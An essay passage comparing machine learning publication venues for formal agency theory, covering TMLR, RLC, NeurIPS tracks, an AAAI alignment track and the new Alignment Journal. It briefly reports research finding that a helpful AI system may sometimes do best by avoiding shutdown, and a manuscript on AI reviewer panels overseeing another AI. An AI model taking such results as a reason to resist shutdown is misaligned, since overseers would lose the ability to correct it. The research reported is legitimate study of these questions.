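When a venue drops a rule, the change is a rough test of whether the rule was keeping good agency papers out. If it was, more of them should appear. If reviewers were instead rejecting the papers because they thought them weak, little should change.

The experiment is badly controlled. Authors may not hear about a new rule, and those who do may still prefer an old venue because a new one carries less prestige with employers. The supply of papers can also fall just as new rules take effect. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal whose rules differ from the conferences' in several relevant ways, opened in 2022, and MIRI lists no papers for that year or the next. A venue may also lower its standards when it changes its rules, and so accept weak papers along with good ones.

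### Venues that care less about importance

TMLR removes several obstacles. Authors can submit at any time of year, and a regular paper can run to 12 pages. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers mainly judge whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims. If it doesn't, the authors can run more experiments or simply claim less. Reviewers also judge whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings and whether the paper explains them clearly.

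*Logical Induction* should do fairly well by these standards, since it supports its claims with proofs and openly states its limits. A small audience would not be a reason to reject it, as long as a few readers were interested. Its clarity is more likely to be a problem, especially since TMLR gave clear writing more weight in August 2026.

TMLR also rejects a smaller share of papers. *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, an audit of nearly 4,800 submissions, puts the journal's rejection rate at about 28%. At ICLR 2026 the rate was about 61%, even without counting withdrawn papers.

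A full count of TMLR's agency papers would be a useful test. At NeurIPS 2021, about one paper in 780 was on agency. At that rate, the roughly 3,400 papers that passed in the audit would include four or five. If a search found twenty, TMLR's rules would probably be letting in work that the conferences don't publish. That wouldn't show that the conferences should have published it, because TMLR doesn't require a result to be important, and the twenty papers might be correct and clear but minor. To rule that out, someone would have to check whether other researchers used them.

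The Journal Track at NeurIPS, where authors present papers that a journal has already accepted, offers a much smaller sample. NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 papers for this year: 64 from TMLR, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. NeurIPS (2025) listed only 34, none from TMLR. Going by the titles, none of the 88 is formal agency theory. The nearest may be "Statistical field theory for Markov decision processes under uncertainty", which applies a tool from physics to the standard model of reinforcement learning.

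Finding no agency paper among these 88 is very weak evidence about how common such papers are in these journals. At a rate of one in 780, the chance of finding none would be 89%. Even at ten times that rate, it would be 32%. The sample also omits most ordinary TMLR papers because, according to ICML, only those with a special certification from the journal are eligible.

The Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC), which first met in 2024, also asks reviewers to concentrate on whether a paper is technically correct and its claims match its evidence. That year it published "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning", by David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan. They argue that the field has focused on modelling environments and neglected agents, that it treats learning as finding the solution to a task when learning could be endless adaptation, and that it relies too heavily on the reward hypothesis.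 They want a model of an agent that is as well understood as the field's standard mathematical model of an environment.

That is very close to the central question of agent foundations. The paper is mostly argument, so a NeurIPS reviewer might have asked what the new result was. But it is hard to say that the bigger conferences had shut this work out, because Abel had already published theory on the reward hypothesis at both NeurIPS and ICML, and he and his coauthors wrote for an audience that knew every concept they criticised. RLC's rules may have helped an established author publish an unusual kind of paper.

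A better experiment has just begun. RLC used to have one deadline a year and assign all its reviewers at the same time. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the conference's papers, acknowledges that these assignments could reflect reviewers' availability more than their expertise. Since October, the journal has taken submissions all year. The editors-in-chief give each paper to an editor who knows the topic, and that editor picks the reviewers. The editors aim to decide within eight weeks.

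The reviewing criteria have hardly changed, so a rise in agency papers would suggest that the old deadlines or the old matching were part of the problem. Because both changed together, it would be unclear which. The first evidence should come in 2027, when authors whose papers the journal accepts by about May present them at the conference. The experiment would cover only theory that counts as reinforcement learning. *Logical Induction* probably doesn't, because its reasoner sets prices but takes no actions and receives no rewards.

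### A track for alignment and a track for arguments

AAAI ran a special track on AI alignment in 2025, so authors didn't have to persuade reviewers that alignment belonged at the conference. The track included "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game", by Andrew Garber and colleagues. It builds on an earlier model in which an AI system that is unsure what a person wants does best by letting the person switch it off. Garber and colleagues suppose that the system and the person each know things the other doesn't. They find that a system trying to help may then sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational, because a person who lacks the system's information might stop an action they would have wanted.

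This is formal agency theory, and an alignment track published it. It is less clear whether the work needed that track to be published. The original off-switch model came from the same Berkeley group as the cooperative game that NeurIPS accepted in 2016, so work on the subject could already get into the main tracks.

Other venues have set aside space for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. NeurIPS ran its first track for them in 2025. It received nearly 700 submissions and accepted 40 of the 496 it considered fully, or about 8%, a third of the main track's rate. According to NeurIPS (2025), the organisers kept the number low to give each accepted paper more attention. The following year they rejected many submissions as AI-written.

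The track suits formal agency theory badly, although it sounds welcoming to people with ideas and no experiments. The organisers passed over some excellent papers because they required specialised expertise that might have limited discussion, or because they focused too much on technical methods. A paper of definitions and proofs could easily have both problems. Authors also couldn't reply to their reviewers directly, and instead filled in a survey that area chairs took into account. A direct reply is especially important when reviewers have misunderstood a new definition.

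Without its definitions and proofs, *Logical Induction* would still argue that reasoners need a theory of mathematical uncertainty and that a betting market is a good way to build one. That might make a decent position paper, and it might lead some readers to the full version. But reviewers would be judging the case for the subject, so readers would learn little about the theorem from the paper's acceptance. The format would better suit an essay like Maxwell's comment that MIRI used "optimization" for two unrelated activities.

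### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, is an attempt to provide a venue for this work, and its stated scope includes agent foundations. Its founders believe that machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities and that conference reviewers are a restricted, rushed and poorly motivated group. By starting a journal, they are assuming that much of the problem lies with the venues.

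Its eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who proposed the cooperative game, and Vanessa Kosoy, whose draft divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016. Others come from mainstream machine learning, including Benjamin Van Roy, a reinforcement learning theorist at Stanford, and Andrew Saxe, a deep learning theorist at University College London. Paul Christiano and Scott Aaronson are on the separate advisory board, which doesn't normally handle papers.

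The journal's editors want claims whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Theorems and formal frameworks qualify, as do conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". The editors will reject benchmark papers without review, along with research agendas and position essays that lack strong technical content. They also invite accounts of failed attempts at formalisation, provided these explain the failure. The journal would be an obvious place for MIRI to explain what went wrong with the theory behind its 2017 programme, if it ever wanted to.

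Reviewers still judge merit under these rules. They must find a paper correct and insightful, and it must be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. That last requirement is stricter than TMLR's, since a paper that might be useful to someone someday doesn't qualify. Schwarz's complaints about clarity and misdescribed rivals would count here as they did in philosophy. But at NeurIPS an author may have to convince a specialist in language models that a question matters, while here it has to matter to alignment researchers, the intended readers.

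To find competent reviewers, the Alignment Journal lists manuscripts publicly so that researchers can volunteer to review them, and its editors can recruit from any field. It also pays reviewers. Under an early plan, they would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with bonuses for speed and for writing a summary that readers see beside the paper. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600.

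If every page of *Logical Induction* counted toward the fee, one standard review would cost $2,700. The founders thought about $3,000 was a reasonable average for all of a paper's reviewers combined. They acknowledge that paying by the page gives editors on a budget a reason to prefer short papers, and they may cap the number of pages that count. Still, a paid reviewer with several weeks is far more likely to understand a long theory than someone reviewing many conference papers at once.

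The organisers tried a simpler version of the scheme on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on alignment theory. They offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. With the summary, the total cost came to around $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference. The organisers had feared quarrels between authors and reviewers over the public summaries but saw very few. They hadn't yet paid or surveyed the reviewers when they reported this, so it isn't known whether the money improved the reviews.

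*The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026), a launch post, announced on 22 October that anyone could submit. That day the journal's home page showed four manuscripts under review and no published papers. One surveys methods for controlling superintelligent AI, focusing on their limitations. The other three are formal agency theory, a much larger share than one in 780.

One of the three manuscripts is about a panel of AI reviewers who vote on what another AI system may do, when no reviewer fully shares the goals of the person they serve. Suppose the person cares equally about profit and safety, one reviewer cares only about profit, and the other cares only about safety. If both must approve, any plan that passes improves both profit and safety, so the person gains. If one objection is allowed, a plan that adds 1 to profit and takes 5 from safety can pass on the first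 reviewer's vote, and the person loses 4. The manuscript proves that, in general, a rule that allows *k* objections is safe for the person exactly when, whichever *k* reviewers are removed, the person's interests can be written as a weighted sum of the remaining reviewers' interests, with no negative weights, plus a term that no feasible plan can make negative.

Another paper extends Richens and colleagues' theorem on world models to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. The third gives conditions under which training an AI system on an imperfect stand-in for human values would fail to rule out a system that leads to catastrophe.

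This is good for the journal, but it isn't clear that the conferences had kept these papers out. ICML published the theorem that the world-model manuscript extends. The manuscript on voting includes experiments and a result about Markov decision processes. None of the three is about logical uncertainty or how a reasoner should think about itself, the parts of agent foundations for which it has been hardest to find machine learning readers. The editors had also invited selected authors to submit before the launch, so the first manuscripts partly reflect whom they asked.

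On launch day, the journal's three theory manuscripts together had one of the six reviewers they needed, while the survey had two of its three. It would be unfair to conclude much from the first day. But if the theory papers are still short of reviewers after a year of payment and open invitations, the shortage can't be blamed on conference software.

### Finding machine learning readers

MIRI's experience suggests that a specialist venue could publish formal theory of agency without attracting more readers in machine learning. Conferences on artificial general intelligence and on the theory of rationality published several of MIRI's earlier papers, but machine learning researchers continued to pay little attention. The core audience is very small. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a five-day meeting at Carnegie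 Mellon University for about 35 people. NeurIPS had more than 500 times as many reviewers in 2025.

The current rules for journal papers make this risk worse. A TMLR paper with the right certification can go on to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and ICLR set up an earlier pilot for about 100 TMLR papers, partly to bring them a broader audience. The scheme covers only TMLR and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, so a paper in the Alignment Journal has no such route, and its authors cannot publish the same work at a conference afterwards. If theorists who would have tried NeurIPS send their papers to the new journal instead, the conferences could end up with even less agency theory.

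Authors can avoid some of this by publishing at a conference first. The journal will consider an expanded version of a conference paper if the expansion adds something substantial, such as new theoretical results. Restoring proofs cut from the short version isn't enough. Garrabrant and colleagues could have submitted a nine-page paper to NeurIPS with the criterion and a few of its consequences, then developed the rest for the journal if the reviewers accepted it.

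The journal's public summaries may also help. Reviewers are supposed to explain a paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and to say who would benefit from reading it. A machine learning researcher who would never open a 130-page paper might read three paragraphs by a reviewer they respect. The journal names reviewers by default when it accepts a paper, so readers can also judge whether the praise came only from people already sympathetic to the subject. This matters because the journal requires a public preprint that names the authors, and the field is so small that many reviewers will know them.

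Publication at a big conference doesn't guarantee readers either. *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026) reports that NeurIPS received around 40,000 submissions in 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Raffel worries that acceptance may soon be no indication of a paper's likely influence. He suggests three new venues, which he lists in "decreasing order of ridiculousness": a journal that accepts only handwritten papers, a journal in which AI systems do all the reviewing, and a conference that invites people whose work from the past year or so has proved influential.

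Raffel was responding to the flood of papers written by AI agents, not to the neglect of theory. The handwritten journal would at least not disadvantage theorists, since they have few plots to draw by hand. The automatic journal could return a decision in minutes, but Raffel expects acceptance there to show only that a paper meets the most basic requirements, which is less than a new definition needs.

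The retrospective conference is the most serious of the three, and it would drop submissions. Committee members would nominate speakers and vet one another's choices, so an agency theorist wouldn't need to satisfy reviewers unfamiliar with the subject. But a year is a short time to find out whether a definition is useful, and members can nominate only work they have noticed. Richens and colleagues might well be invited to present their theorem on world models, but Garrabrant and colleagues would probably have had to wait much longer for an invitation.
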